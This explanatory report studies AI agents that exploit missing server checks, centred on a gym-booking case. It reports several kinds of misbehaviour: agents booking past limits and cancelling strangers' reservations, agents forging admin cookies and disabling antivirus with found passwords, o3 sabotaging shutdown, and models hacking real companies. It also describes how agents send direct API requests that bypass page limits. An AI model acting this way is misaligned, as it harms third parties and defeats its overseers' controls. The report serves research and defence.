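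### How common the missing checks are

The largest data set comes from OWASP, which ranks the main risks in web applications every few years. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) puts broken access control first, as the previous edition did, and reports that on average 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of the 40 CWE weaknesses in that category. OWASP asked organisations to donate their test results from 2021 onwards and received data on more than 2.8 million applications. The donors included the security-testing company Veracode, the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd and several anonymous organisations. The sample is therefore not random and covers only applications that somebody had chosen to test. OWASP also acknowledges that the results largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically, so they probably undercount ownership and business-rule flaws.

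Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* cites the 3.73% figure but also quotes OWASP as stating that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. The two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post with the same title as OWASP's list, gives some of the underlying statistics, including an average incidence rate of 3.74% for the category and a maximum of 20.15%. If a single weakness turned up in a fifth of the applications in one set of tests, then 3.7% is probably an average across individual weaknesses, and the share of applications with at least one of the forty must be higher. The post also gives a maximum test coverage of 100%, meaning that in at least one case every application underwent the test. Somebody may have misread that figure as the share of applications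 that were vulnerable.

So the share of applications with at least one access-control flaw is probably well above 4% and below 100%, and the published numbers do not narrow the range much further. The category is also broader than the gym's problem, since it includes flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests to other machines. Nobody can work out from these data how likely a given booking system is to let members cancel one another's places.

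The best-known public register of vulnerabilities assigns a CVE number to each flaw reported in a named product. CVELogic's *CWE-639* lists 1,966 CVEs for the ownership flaw, the newest from July 2026, and Radical Notion's *CWE-602* lists 174 for checks that exist only in the client. A larger database combines CVEs with other records, such as GitHub's, so the same flaw can appear twice. GCVE's *CWE-639* lists 5,484 records from that database, and GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* lists 285. One of these records describes a missing check on a deletion, like the one at the gym. In Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems, the administrator of one organisation could delete pending invitations in another.

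Ownership flaws outnumber client-only checks by more than ten to one on either count, but this is weak evidence about which is more common in practice. A researcher who finds that one user can delete another's data will almost certainly report it, but someone who finds that a gym's seven-day limit isn't enforced may not consider it a security flaw. These registers also mainly cover products that customers install themselves, so a flaw in a hosted booking service often never gets a number.

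Radical Notion lists 174 entries for CWE-602, and 84 of them are from 2026, which is not over yet. The count doesn't show whether programmers are making the mistake more often, more people are looking for it (perhaps with AI tools), or those who file reports are labelling them more carefully.

### Old flaws and new callers

TechRepublic concludes that the weaknesses in Aikido's test remain conventional security problems, whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent. This is clearly right about the flaws themselves, because a server that makes the right checks blocks an agent just as it blocks a human attacker. CVEFeed's *CWE-602* dates the catalogue entry for client-only checks to May 2007, and its *CWE-639* dates the entry for the ownership flaw to January 2008. Automated exploitation is not new either. ACSC, CISA and NSA warned in 2023 that attackers could use automated tools to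 find and exploit these flaws at scale, and their examples include a 2012 breach that exposed the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners.

Agents may still make a difference. *This is going to hurt part 4 security at machine speed*, a blog post by the software company Conduction, argues that a human attacker might never have found the gym's flaw, whereas an agent found it while running an errand. The flaw was probably not hard to find. OWASP rates object-level failures as easy to exploit and detect, and a competent tester who examined the gym's API would have tried to cancel someone else's booking early on. But few people had any reason to examine it. A professional thief would gain nothing from a pilates booking, and most members who wanted one could not have written the API request.

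An agent has the skill to write requests and a user who wants something from the service, such as a gym class. A service whose records have no value to attackers can therefore receive unusual requests from its customers' agents, and the customers may not know. The ASD's notice on the gym case describes a tendency to find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective, and such a shortcut can matter to a customer even when the service has nothing worth stealing.

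The number of such requests could also grow quickly. If a supplier's gyms have 200,000 members in total, and 1% of them let an agent book a class every week, agents will attempt 2,000 bookings a week. If one in a thousand of those attempts includes a request that the page could not have produced, the server will receive two such requests a week. All these numbers are invented, but before agents, the number for a gym's waitlist was probably close to zero.

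Operators may find these requests harder to notice than an ordinary attack. ACSC, CISA and NSA advise them to establish what normal traffic looks like, and say that 403 and 404 errors are associated with attempts to try many identifiers in turn. All three breaches they describe exposed data on a large scale, which tends to leave a record of many requests. By the agent's account, the gym's server refused only a few requests, so an alarm set to detect thousands of failures would not have gone off.

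## How an agent reaches an operation the page does not offer

When a customer clicks a greyed-out date on a page's calendar, nothing happens, and most people give up or phone. An agent can read the code behind the calendar, work out what the page would have sent for an open date, and send a similar request for the greyed-out one. Nearly all of this is ordinary work for developers connecting one system to another.

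### From a greyed-out date to a direct request

Suppose on Monday 8 June, member A of the invented gym asks an agent to book the six o'clock spin class on Thursday 10 September. A doesn't mention the seven-day window and may not know about it. The agent opens the booking page, moves the calendar to September and clicks the tenth, but nothing happens.

At this point the agent can't tell a rule from a fault. Clicks go wrong for many reasons in automated browsing, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists timing, window layout, passing notifications and hidden application state among them. A reasonable next step is to read the page's code, which at the gym contains something like this:

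```
BOOKING_WINDOW_DAYS = 7
greyOut(dates later than today + BOOKING_WINDOW_DAYS)
onClick(date): send("createReservation", class, date)
```

The second line explains why the click failed. The third names the operation that books a class, without which the browser could not book anything. Rehme and colleagues found their target's back-end address in this kind of file, and they call such a finding common and often unremarkable. If members and staff share one app, the file may also name operations that members never see. Many GraphQL servers also list all their operations on request, unless the operator has turned that feature off. The reports on Bird's gym do not explain how his agent learned which operations existed.

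The agent can also read the browser's network log, which can record every request the browser sends and every reply it receives. Booking one permitted class then shows the agent the exact format of a booking request. Software testers use the same logs. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) recorded them from 18 live websites to assess the quality of the sites' APIs.

Some developers have automated the whole procedure. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a tool that works with OpenClaw and several other harnesses. It filters advertising and images out of the traffic and turns the remaining requests into descriptions of callable operations, which other people's agents can use. On 20 sites that were new to it, Unbrowse took a median of 8.2 seconds and succeeded on 18. *WALT* (2025) similarly instructs an agent to explore a website and write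 a specification of what users can do there, including creating, editing and deleting content.

Once the agent knows the request format, it can send createReservation directly with A's cookie and set the date to 10 September instead of 11 June. If the page alone enforces the booking window, A gets the September class.

### Why an agent would skip the page

Direct requests are faster than an automated browser. In a comparison by Tham and colleagues on 94 websites, the average time was 950 milliseconds for direct requests and 3,404 for the browser. Those were repeat visits to look up facts such as prices, and Tham's company makes Unbrowse, so the figures are a best case. The researchers also concede that using a site's internal operations without its agreement is a legal "grey area".

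The argument that agents are more reliable when they bypass the page is weaker than it was. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) found that, on sites with good API support, agents did better through the API than by clicking. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) still calls clicking brittle, because a leading browser agent completed 62% of the tasks in a standard test but only 35% of those that involved several sites. But in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues gave the same models 729 office tasks, both with and without a browser. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the gym case, working without a browser greatly reduced the cost but barely changed the completion rate. It completed 79.9% of the tasks through a browser at an average cost of $3.97, 78.7% through a command line at $1.22, and 79.2% with a single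 tool for sending API requests at $0.25.

Agents that have both a browser and a command line don't always use the more efficient one. When Bechard and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 both, it took 82% of its actions through the browser, even though its instructions favoured the command line for work with data. But it created new records almost exclusively through the command line. A booking is a new record, so an agent would probably leave the page to make one.

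### Where integration work ends

A program that books A's spin class every week has to change the date each time, for example from 11 June to 18 June. Changing it to 10 September instead would break the gym's rule, but the program would be editing the same field. Similarly, to give up A's place on the waitlist, an agent copies A's record number from a list that may also include B's.

An agent that has read the gym's code has seen a value named BOOKING_WINDOW_DAYS, which is a fairly plain statement of policy. But the agent found it while looking for the cause of a failed click, so it can mistake the rule for another technical obstacle.

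Refusals are also ambiguous, because servers reject many requests for reasons unrelated to permission. In one of Bechard and colleagues' tasks, an agent ordering an iPad misplaced some quotation marks and then tried addresses that did not exist, which produced "404 Not Found" errors. It succeeded by saving the request in a file and trying other addresses. Users want agents to persist in this way. An agent ought to stop when it receives a 403, the code for a refusal, but status codes are not always reliable. One operation in the same tests returned the code for success and had no effect.

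Agents also find workarounds that nobody planned. Bechard and colleagues tested an agent with a fixed set of tools, none of which could directly reach the data that some tasks required. In 12 ordinary office tasks, the agent got the data by using those tools to create and run a small program on the server, which the platform allowed.

Bird's agent tested the gym's cancellation flaw by trying to cancel the place of the person at the top of the waitlist, so the test itself was harmful. A professional tester would open two accounts and try to cancel one account's booking from the other. An agent with one login can only test for a missing ownership check on a stranger's record, and if the check is missing, the stranger loses their place.

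### A person, a script and an agent at the same gym

Member A could try to get the September class in person, with a script that a programmer has written, or through an agent.

| | Person at the page | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller sees | The calendar and its buttons | The parts of each reply that the programmer chose to read | The page, its code, the traffic and the text of every error |
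| What the caller tries | A permitted date, or a call to the front desk | The same request on a schedule | Other dates, record numbers or operations |
| Cost of another attempt | A few minutes | Almost nothing to repeat, but a programmer's time to change | Seconds, and often a few cents |

Bechard and colleagues' command-line agents made about 9 to 15 tool calls per task. Opus 4.6 cost $1.22 per task, so one more call would cost roughly ten cents. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed whole tasks for an average of nine cents. A person who wanted to try a different record number would first have to learn how to write the request, which might take an evening.

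The script's programmer has also read the page's code and could put a September date in the request, but a person would make that decision before the script runs. An agent may face the choice in the middle of the task, when nobody is watching.

An agent that keeps notes may need to discover an operation only once. When Bechard and colleagues let an agent keep notes between tasks, its average cost on one platform fell from $0.78 to $0.44. Most of the notes concerned pitfalls. One described a setting in an accounting program that worked the opposite way from its name, so switching it on allowed invoices without sales orders. An agent could also note a missing date check and exploit it in later tasks.

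### How well models find these flaws

Researchers who measure this skill tell the model to look for flaws, so their results don't show whether it would look for them unprompted during a task such as booking a class.

In early tests, success depended heavily on giving the agent a description of the flaw. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts tests in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws with a description of each, and 7% without. Later systems rely less on descriptions. *PenForge* (2026) reports that its system, given no descriptions, exploited 12 of a different set of 40 web flaws within five attempts, with a 20.5% success rate for single attempts. The best earlier system exploited 4 of the 40 and had a single-attempt success rate of 8%.

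Agents score much higher on practice targets. *Mako* (2026) lists successful runs on 104 hacking challenges. Fifteen of these involved ownership flaws, and the agent solved them in a median of eight steps. Mako's developers reported these results themselves, and such challenges contain a planted flaw and often hints, which the agent read in page comments and banners. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that a browser agent detected 78% of access-control flaws, with 12% false positives. The evaluation covered four test applications in which the researchers had already found 47 flaws of all kinds by hand.

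Flaws in real software are harder to find. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 business-logic flaws that developers had disclosed and fixed since January 2025. They rebuilt each vulnerable application and disguised its name. Each agent received a login, a statement of the goal, 20 minutes and a $5 budget. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six agents, found the intended flaw in 23.1% of its attempts, and in 19.7% without the source code, which an agent running an errand would not normally have. Together, the six found 63 of the 132 flaws. The scoring ignored any other genuine flaws the agents found, so these rates somewhat understate how often they found any flaw.

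Giving the agents more time helped little. Yang and colleagues retried ten unsolved flaws, allowing an hour and $50 per attempt and adding two newer OpenAI models. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the test doesn't show what that model can do.

In 35% of the unsuccessful attempts, the agent did not work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce, which was the most common reason for failure. Other agents had the right idea but carried out the test incorrectly. One tried to check whether a user could delete another user's passkey (a stored login credential), but it first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, so there was no passkey left to test.

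An agent at the gym would have an easier time in one respect, because the calendar displays the rule. It would also normally know which software it was using. When Yang and colleagues restored the names of 20 applications, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, partly because models recalled details of the products. Knowing the name might help less with an obscure booking system.

Searching source code is a different skill, and agents that do it raise many false alarms. The security company Semgrep had two coding agents examine 11 open-source web applications. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that 14% of Claude Code's findings were real. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) adds a third agent and focuses on ownership flaws. The prompt told the agents that such flaws existed, and they reported 15 real ones and 93 false ones.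 Claude Code was right in 11 of the 16 cases where it flagged code with no check, the kind of gap that Bird's agent described. It was wrong in all 37 cases where the application made the check in another file or through its framework.

Newer tools seem to raise fewer false alarms, but they still miss most of the flaws. Semgrep (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos model on four code collections in which reviewers had labelled 275 places as vulnerable or safe. About 80% of the model's reports were correct, but it found only 13.9% of the known ownership flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. Semgrep's own product found 59.9%, but raised more false alarms. These results need independent confirmation because Semgrep was comparing its own product with its rivals'.

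A false report of a missing check takes up the time of the developer who reads it, while an agent that wrongly suspects a missing check on a live service can send the request and get a refusal, which costs a few cents. If the check is in fact missing, the same request changes somebody's record.

There is less evidence about what agents do when nobody has asked them to find flaws. Bechard and colleagues checked every data-changing request in their office tasks and found that unintended changes were rare. However, they set no adversarial tasks and examined the requests rather than the final state of the data. Bird had not asked his agent to look for flaws, and TechRepublic reports that Aikido's researchers never told the model to exploit one in their imitation of the gym.

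## Why an agent uses a flaw it has found, and how often

Aikido's imitation of the gym is probably the most direct attempt to measure how often an agent on an errand exploits a missing check. The company published its results on 25 August 2026, about two weeks after the ABC report on Bird's agent.

### Ten conversations with an imitation gym

Aikido built a web application with a GraphQL API, filled it with invented members and gave it the two flaws that Bird's agent had described. The server did not enforce the booking window, and it did not check that a booking belonged to the member cancelling it. The researchers ran a version of OpenClaw released on 1 April, around the time of Bird's episode, with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in his case. They left the model's safety training in place but switched off extended thinking, which lets the model write out its reasoning before it acts.

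They then held ten conversations with the agent, totaling 1,130 messages and tool calls. TechRepublic reports that the agent got around the booking window in nine conversations, and in five of those it did so after the user's first message. In two conversations it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking, then stopped on its own.

The agent's message from the first run appears in *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News. The agent had cancelled a confirmed booking, and the system had automatically given the place to the first person on the waitlist. The agent wrote that it "shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation" and that "one real member did lose their spot". Tom's Hardware reports that Bird's agent had also apologised, writing "I should have been more careful". The cancellation in Aikido's test was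 more serious than what Bird's agent did, because the member lost a place in the class, not just in the queue.

The agent's message in Aikido's test suggests that, at least in that run, it did not treat the gym as a game in which nobody could get hurt. It might have done so, because the member was not real and language models can often tell when somebody is testing them.

Aikido also sampled 16 points at which the model chose its next step, and calculated that the most likely choice had an average probability of 96.38%. If that is typical, the model would nearly always make the same decision again from the same point in a conversation, and differences between runs would come mostly from the opening prompt and early events. The average doesn't show whether the likely choice was to use a flaw or leave it alone.

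### What ten runs can establish

Aikido never asked the agent to exploit a vulnerability, but according to The Hacker News, all ten opening prompts directed it to examine the site's API or back end, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for consistent bookings. Most members who want to book a class would not suggest examining the API. The page's limits have no effect there, and a user who mentions a limit while making a request may seem to be hinting at a way around it.

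Aikido published no comparison runs in which the user just asks for a class, so the nine bypasses show how readily this agent ignored the booking window after a user had pointed it at the API. The rate for plain requests could be much lower. It is presumably not zero, since Bird says he hadn't asked about the window when his agent told him about the early bookings.

The prompts are less of a problem for the two cancellations, because a request to look at an API gives an agent no obvious reason to cancel a stranger's booking. However, an agent already exploring the API's operations may be more likely to try them.

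Ten runs are also too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 99.7% for the bypass rate, based on nine bypasses, and about 2.5% to 56% for the cancellation rate, based on two cancellations. If the agent's true cancellation rate were 2.5%, two or more cancellations in ten runs would happen only about one time in forty. If the true rate were 56%, two or fewer would be about equally rare. Every rate in between is reasonably compatible with what Aikido saw.

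In seven runs the agent bypassed the booking window but left other members' bookings alone, and it never did the reverse. If it had been equally willing to do either, a result this lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time. The agent may have distinguished between breaking a gym's policy and harming another member. But the prompts also gave it more reason to book early than to cancel a booking, which may explain part of the difference.

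The intervals account only for chance, not for how results might differ with another application, harness or model, and Aikido tested only one of each. Its researchers expected that extended thinking would make the model refuse more often, and they cautioned against generalising to Claude or to agents in general. OpenClaw has also changed, with 168 further versions released by 25 August. Aikido sells security testing, so it benefits when people worry about flaws like these, but it put its evaluation on GitHub, where other researchers can check it for mistakes or repeat the runs with a newer model.

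### Other tests of agents that cross limits

Truffle Security, another security company, used tasks closer to what a customer might ask an agent to do. According to Truffle's summary, as relayed in Contra's *Protect Your Website*, Truffle gave agents simple research tasks on copies of company websites. When the legitimate way to get the information was broken, the agents found and exploited SQL injection flaws to finish the task. These flaws occur when a server passes text from a request to its database without checking it, so a carefully worded search can make the database run a command. The Medicare portal seems to have had a related weakness.

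The broken path in Truffle's test probably matters a great deal, because an agent that can finish its task properly has little reason to look for a flaw. Bird's gym also offered no proper way to jump the queue, so his agent, much like those in Truffle's test, could either report failure or find another way.

Agents sometimes defeat checks that do exist. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the security company Irregular's account of its own experiments, describes agents working on the simulated network of an invented firm, MegaCorp. A lead agent asked a second agent to fetch a document from the firm's internal wiki, but the wiki denied access. The lead agent would not accept this as a reason to fail. The second agent then read the wiki's source code, found a secret key that a programmer had left in it, and used the key to forge an administrator's session cookie.

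In another of Irregular's scenarios, an agent that ran a backup server had to download a file, but antivirus software blocked the download because the file was malware. The agent tried to turn the software off but lacked the necessary rights. It then searched local scripts, found an administrator's password, used it to turn the software off, and downloaded the file.

Irregular reports that agents did such things in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to compare with Aikido's figures. Human instruction probably contributed to the wiki attack, although Irregular attributes it to agents talking to each other. Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that the lead agent was instructed to be a "strong manager" and to have its sub-agents "creatively work around any obstacles". An agent could reasonably count a refused request as an obstacle. The instructions did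 not mention security or hacking, so the agents were encouraged but chose the method themselves. In a third scenario, two agents got a password past a filter and into a social media post at a malicious user's request, so that case is less relevant to agents working for honest users.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers a firmer number because it counted its runs. In August 2026 it reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, doing hacking exercises under deliberately permissive conditions, took 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised, spread across 10 of 122 runs. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the institute's account. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed the exercise in every run in which it overstepped, partly because people were watching and platforms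 had defences, and partly because it ran out of tokens, the units in which a model's text is measured. The institute brought in GitHub, the models' developers and government security bodies.

Agents overstepped in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would be misleading, because an agent that has overstepped once in a run is probably more likely to do so again. The 8% can't be applied to gym bookings either, because these agents had been told to break into something, and their mistake was to do it outside the exercise.

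Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found a lower rate. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning that the models took a role too far or pursued a goal too hard. The jobs involved coding and research rather than tasks on third-party websites.

Some results from 2025 support the same conclusion. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Bondarenko and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes cheated at chess by tampering with the game's environment, though the researchers had not suggested it.

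These rates fall as the misconduct gets worse. The agents booked too early in 90% of runs, took a stranger's place in 20%, strayed onto the live internet in 8% and committed sabotage in 2% or 3%. Models may weigh how serious an action is, but these rates don't establish that. They mostly come from different models with different instructions, and the steepest drop, from 90% to 20%, is between two figures from the same ten conversations.

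### What Anthropic knew about Opus 4.6

Anthropic had noticed the tendency before it released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In the model's system card, a document describing its test results and risks, Anthropic warned that the model could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use. TechRepublic explains this as taking risky actions without first seeking permission. Anthropic wrote that this behaviour and the model's ability to conceal sabotage had both increased, but that neither had reached "levels that affected our deployment assessment".

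The card's finding makes Aikido's result more believable, because Anthropic sells the model and has no reason to exaggerate how reckless it is, as a security company might. But the finding is a general statement about computer use, so it can't replace a measured rate for bookings, and Anthropic evidently considered the problem tolerable.

The card also reports that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5, as The Hacker News notes. These figures are compatible with the idea that Anthropic made the model more compliant and therefore less careful, but they are poor evidence for it. They measure how the model responds to requests, whereas the gym agents went wrong in the middle of a task that nobody would expect them to refuse.

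In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company as saying that in some cases "our older model" continued its attack even after receiving evidence that it was no longer in an exercise. Anthropic singled out the older model, so its newer ones may have responded better to such evidence, but with only three incidents the difference could also be luck.

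### Explanations for the agent's choice

Bird asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waitlist. In everyday English, "Can you open the window?" is a request, and an agent may take "Can you move me up?" the same way. This would explain why Bird's agent acted instead of just answering yes or no. It doesn't explain why the agent removed somebody else to do it. An instruction to move Bird up doesn't include that, and a human assistant who took the question as an order would still have balked at it. The agent also didn't treat everything Bird said as an order to act at once, since it waited for his approval before emailing the software supplier.

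Both agents described the cancellation as a test. Schneier quotes ABC News as reporting that Bird's agent had removed the other gym-goer "as part of the testing of its capabilities", and the agent in Aikido's first run regretted having "tested that on a real reservation". Programmers often test a command by running it, and if it fails they read the error and try again. This is harmless on a practice system, where many coding tasks take place, but on a live booking system the test cancels a real booking. With only one login, the agent could test the flaw only on a stranger's booking.

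Aikido's first run fits this explanation well. The freed place went to the person at the top of the waitlist, and the agent described the outcome in its message as harm to a member, not as a gain for the user. An agent that cancelled the booking only to get its user into the class would presumably have mentioned whether it had worked. However, the evidence consists of the agents' own descriptions. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action afterwards, whatever led to it, and "I was testing" makes the agent look better than most other reasons would. Extended thinking was switched off, so Aikido had no written reasoning from before the cancellation to compare with the agent's description.

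An agent may also take a server's acceptance as permission. Bird's agent cancelled the place that the server let it cancel, and it did not claim to have looked for a way around the server's refusals. According to Anthropic's explanation of its July incidents, quoted by Willison (2026), Claude assumed that every system it could reach was part of the exercise. Claude got in through weak passwords and endpoints that required no login, and it attacked one company because that company's name matched a fictional one in the test.

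However, Irregular's agents continued after a plain refusal, so acceptance by the server is not always necessary. Aikido's agent apologised for a cancellation that the server had accepted, so it probably did not think acceptance meant the cancellation was allowed. In the runs where the user had mentioned the seven-day limit, the agent knew about the rule and could not have inferred from the server's acceptance that there wasn't one. It could still have concluded that the gym didn't care much about the rule, as many people do when a rule isn't enforced.

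A more general explanation is that developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and reinforcing whatever leads to success. If the measure of success leaves something out, such as the interests of other gym members, the model can learn to score well in ways the developer never wanted. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. Tris Simondsen, a reader of Schneier's blog, made this argument about the AISI runs, writing that the models were not going rogue but optimising what their developers had given them in an "underspecified environment". IBM's *ai hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem* quotes company experts who attribute the year's incidents to agents aggressively pursuing the goals they were assigned. One of them, the engineer Olivia Buzek, asked whether developers want models that can do any task or models that refuse some.

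In the July incidents, for example, Claude needed an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to upload a package as one step in its exercise. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. When Claude couldn't find a free phone number, it tried to obtain money to pay for one. Each step makes sense as a means to the next, and Anthropic reports that Claude worked only on the task it had been set. Irregular's experiments suggest that instructions can add to the effect of training. Prompts such as "this task is urgent and must be completed" are standard in agent design and make agents more likely to treat a security control as an obstacle.

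But the reward for completion doesn't explain why the agent left other members' bookings alone in eight of Aikido's ten conversations, since the reward would apply to all ten. It also doesn't explain why the agent stopped after the cancellation instead of using the flaw further. Something else in the model's training evidently discourages this behavior. Outsiders can't examine the training, so they can only infer what it rewarded from how the model behaves.

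Oliver Smith, who worked on the test at Aikido, offered two explanations. One is that safeguards may overreact to explicit requests and underreact to indirect ones. If a user writes "delete that person's booking", a model trained to decline harmful requests can recognise the harm in the request itself. If the user writes "see whether you can get me in", the harm first appears several steps later, in a tool call that the model composes. Aikido's prompts were indirect, and the agent bypassed the booking window in nine runs out of ten.

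Half of Smith's suggestion has some support, but the other half is doubtful for this model, which hardly overreacts if it refuses only 0.04% of harmless requests. The results also don't show how often the same agent complies when a user asks outright for a stranger's booking to be cancelled. If it complied just as often, the indirectness of the prompts would not explain its behaviour.

Smith's other explanation is that models lose track of the ethical context during a long series of actions. Aikido's conversations averaged 113 messages and tool calls, most of which would have concerned class lists, dates and error messages. By the time the agent sends the cancellation, the fact that record 5207 belongs to someone who wants to attend the spin class may have come up much earlier, or not at all. In Irregular's password scenario, one agent at first refused to approve the post as a security risk.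 It gave in after the other agent argued that management had approved the content and that a failure would cost the company money.

In that example the agent was persuaded, which is not quite the same as losing track. The timing in Aikido's runs also fits this explanation poorly. Five of the nine bypasses came after only the user's first message, so a long exchange with the user was not necessary, though the agent may have made many tool calls before it replied. In the first run, the agent recognised the harm right after causing it. If it had forgotten that bookings belong to people, the server's success message would not have reminded it. More likely, the agent knew this all along but did not apply it before acting. Aikido's expectation that extended thinking would produce more refusals fits this reading.

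More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to the two flaws. For the booking window, the simplest account is that the user wanted bookings, had pointed at the API and wouldn't mind a broken rule, and that the agent put completing the task ahead of a limit when breaking it hurt nobody in particular. For the cancellations, the explanation that fits best is that the agent tested the flaw by using it and didn't consider who would be harmed by the test.

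### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn a good deal by repeating Aikido's test with one change at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a question as an order | Compare "Can you move me up?" with "Is there any way to move up? I haven't decided yet" | Cancellations mostly follow the first wording |
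| The agent tests by doing | Give the user a spare account for trying things out | The agent cancels the spare account's booking and leaves strangers alone |
| The agent takes acceptance as permission | Have the server refuse the first cancellation but accept a slightly altered one | The agent stops at the refusal |
| Training rewards completion | Compare a model before and after its training on agent tasks | The later version uses the flaws more often |
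| Safeguards miss indirect requests | Ask outright for the removal of the first person on the waitlist | The agent refuses this but still cancels after a vague request |
| The model loses the ethical context | Present the same choice after 5 tool calls and after 100 | Cancellations are more common after 100 |

Only a developer could compare a model before and after training, because the public never gets the earlier version. Anyone with Aikido's application and an API account could run the other comparisons.

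Testing whether the prompt affects the number of cancellations would take more than ten runs with each version. If a repeat of the test with plain booking requests produced no cancellations in ten runs, against Aikido's two, the difference could be chance. Even if the change of prompt had no effect, both cancellations would fall among Aikido's ten runs about one time in four. The booking window is easier to study because the agent bypassed it so often, and a drop from nine bypasses to three would be hard to attribute to chance.

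### From a rate to a number of incidents

To see how much depends on these rates, suppose users send agents on 1,000 errands, 5% of the services the agents visit have a flaw that would help with the errand, and an agent that comes across such a flaw uses it 20% of the time. The 20% is the rate of cancellations in Aikido's test, and the other two numbers are invented.

1,000 errands × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10 expected incidents

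Even if all three numbers were exactly right, the count would still vary by chance, usually between 4 and 17. The uncertainty about the 20% matters more, because the expected number is about 1 at the lower end of Aikido's interval and about 28 at the upper end. The share of flawed services is at least as uncertain, since it can't be worked out from the published statistics on access control. The table gives the expected number of incidents per 1,000 errands for three possible shares.

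| Share of services with a useful flaw | Agent uses it 2.5% of the time | 20% | 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| 20% | 5 | 40 | 111 |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest, and the true number could fall outside the table's range because Aikido's prompts may have raised the rate. The calculation also assumes that the agent always notices the flaw, but an agent that books an open class through the calendar never finds out what cancelReservation would accept.

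At Aikido's rate of 90%, the same 1,000 errands would produce about 45 incidents involving the booking window, or between 28 and 50 across the rate's interval. Most would be early bookings that do little harm to other members, and a gym might never notice them.

If agents given a plain booking request cancel a stranger's booking about 20% of the time, about 250 runs would measure that rate to within five percentage points either way. If they hardly ever do it, researchers would need about 300 runs without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. 300 conversations as long as Aikido's would cost a little over $3,000 at roughly ten cents per tool call, which is the estimate for Opus 4.6 from the office tasks.

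## Checks that belong on the server

Service operators control only one number in that estimate, the share of services with a useful flaw. If a server checks who owns a reservation before cancelling it, a request to cancel a stranger's place fails, however willing the agent is to make it. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* claims that a weakness in the software at Bird's gym has been fixed. It gives no source, but the repair would probably take only a few lines of code.

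### Repairing cancelReservation

The invented gym's server might have started with this function, written here in simplified code:

```
cancelReservation(request):
    member = memberFromSession(request.cookie)
    if there is no member: refuse
    delete the reservation numbered request.reservation
    reply "cancelled"
```

The function establishes that A is asking, but the deletion doesn't depend on the result. Anyone with a login can delete any reservation. A repaired version has five steps:

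```
cancelReservation(request):
    member = memberFromSession(request.cookie)                   # 1
    if there is no member: refuse
    record = load the reservation numbered request.reservation   # 2
    if there is no record: refuse
    if record.owner is not member and member is not staff:       # 3
        refuse
    if the class has already started: refuse                     # 4
    mark record as cancelled                                     # 5
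    reply "cancelled"
```

In step 1, the server takes the member's identity from the session, which it keeps itself. A caller can write anything in the request body, so reading the member's name from there would let one member act as another. Stack Overflow proposes a similar repair for the account-recovery function that thieves abused at Meta. The function would receive the verified identity of the person behind the session and refuse unless that person owns the account, so nothing typed in the chat could change the result.

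Step 2 loads the record to find its owner, and step 3 lets either the owner or an employee cancel it. Step 4 applies the gym's policy before the server acts. Steps 2 to 5 should run as a single database transaction, so no other request can change the record between the check and the cancellation.

The same order works for createReservation, with a different rule at step 4:

```
    if request.date is later than today + 7 days:
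        refuse "Members can book up to seven days ahead"
```

When a check depends on today's date, the server has to take that date from its own clock. The wording of a refusal matters more than it used to, because an agent may mistake an unexplained error for a technical fault. For agents, a sentence that states the rule is better than the simple message or status code that OWASP considers sufficient for many failed checks. It also gives the agent something accurate to tell its user.

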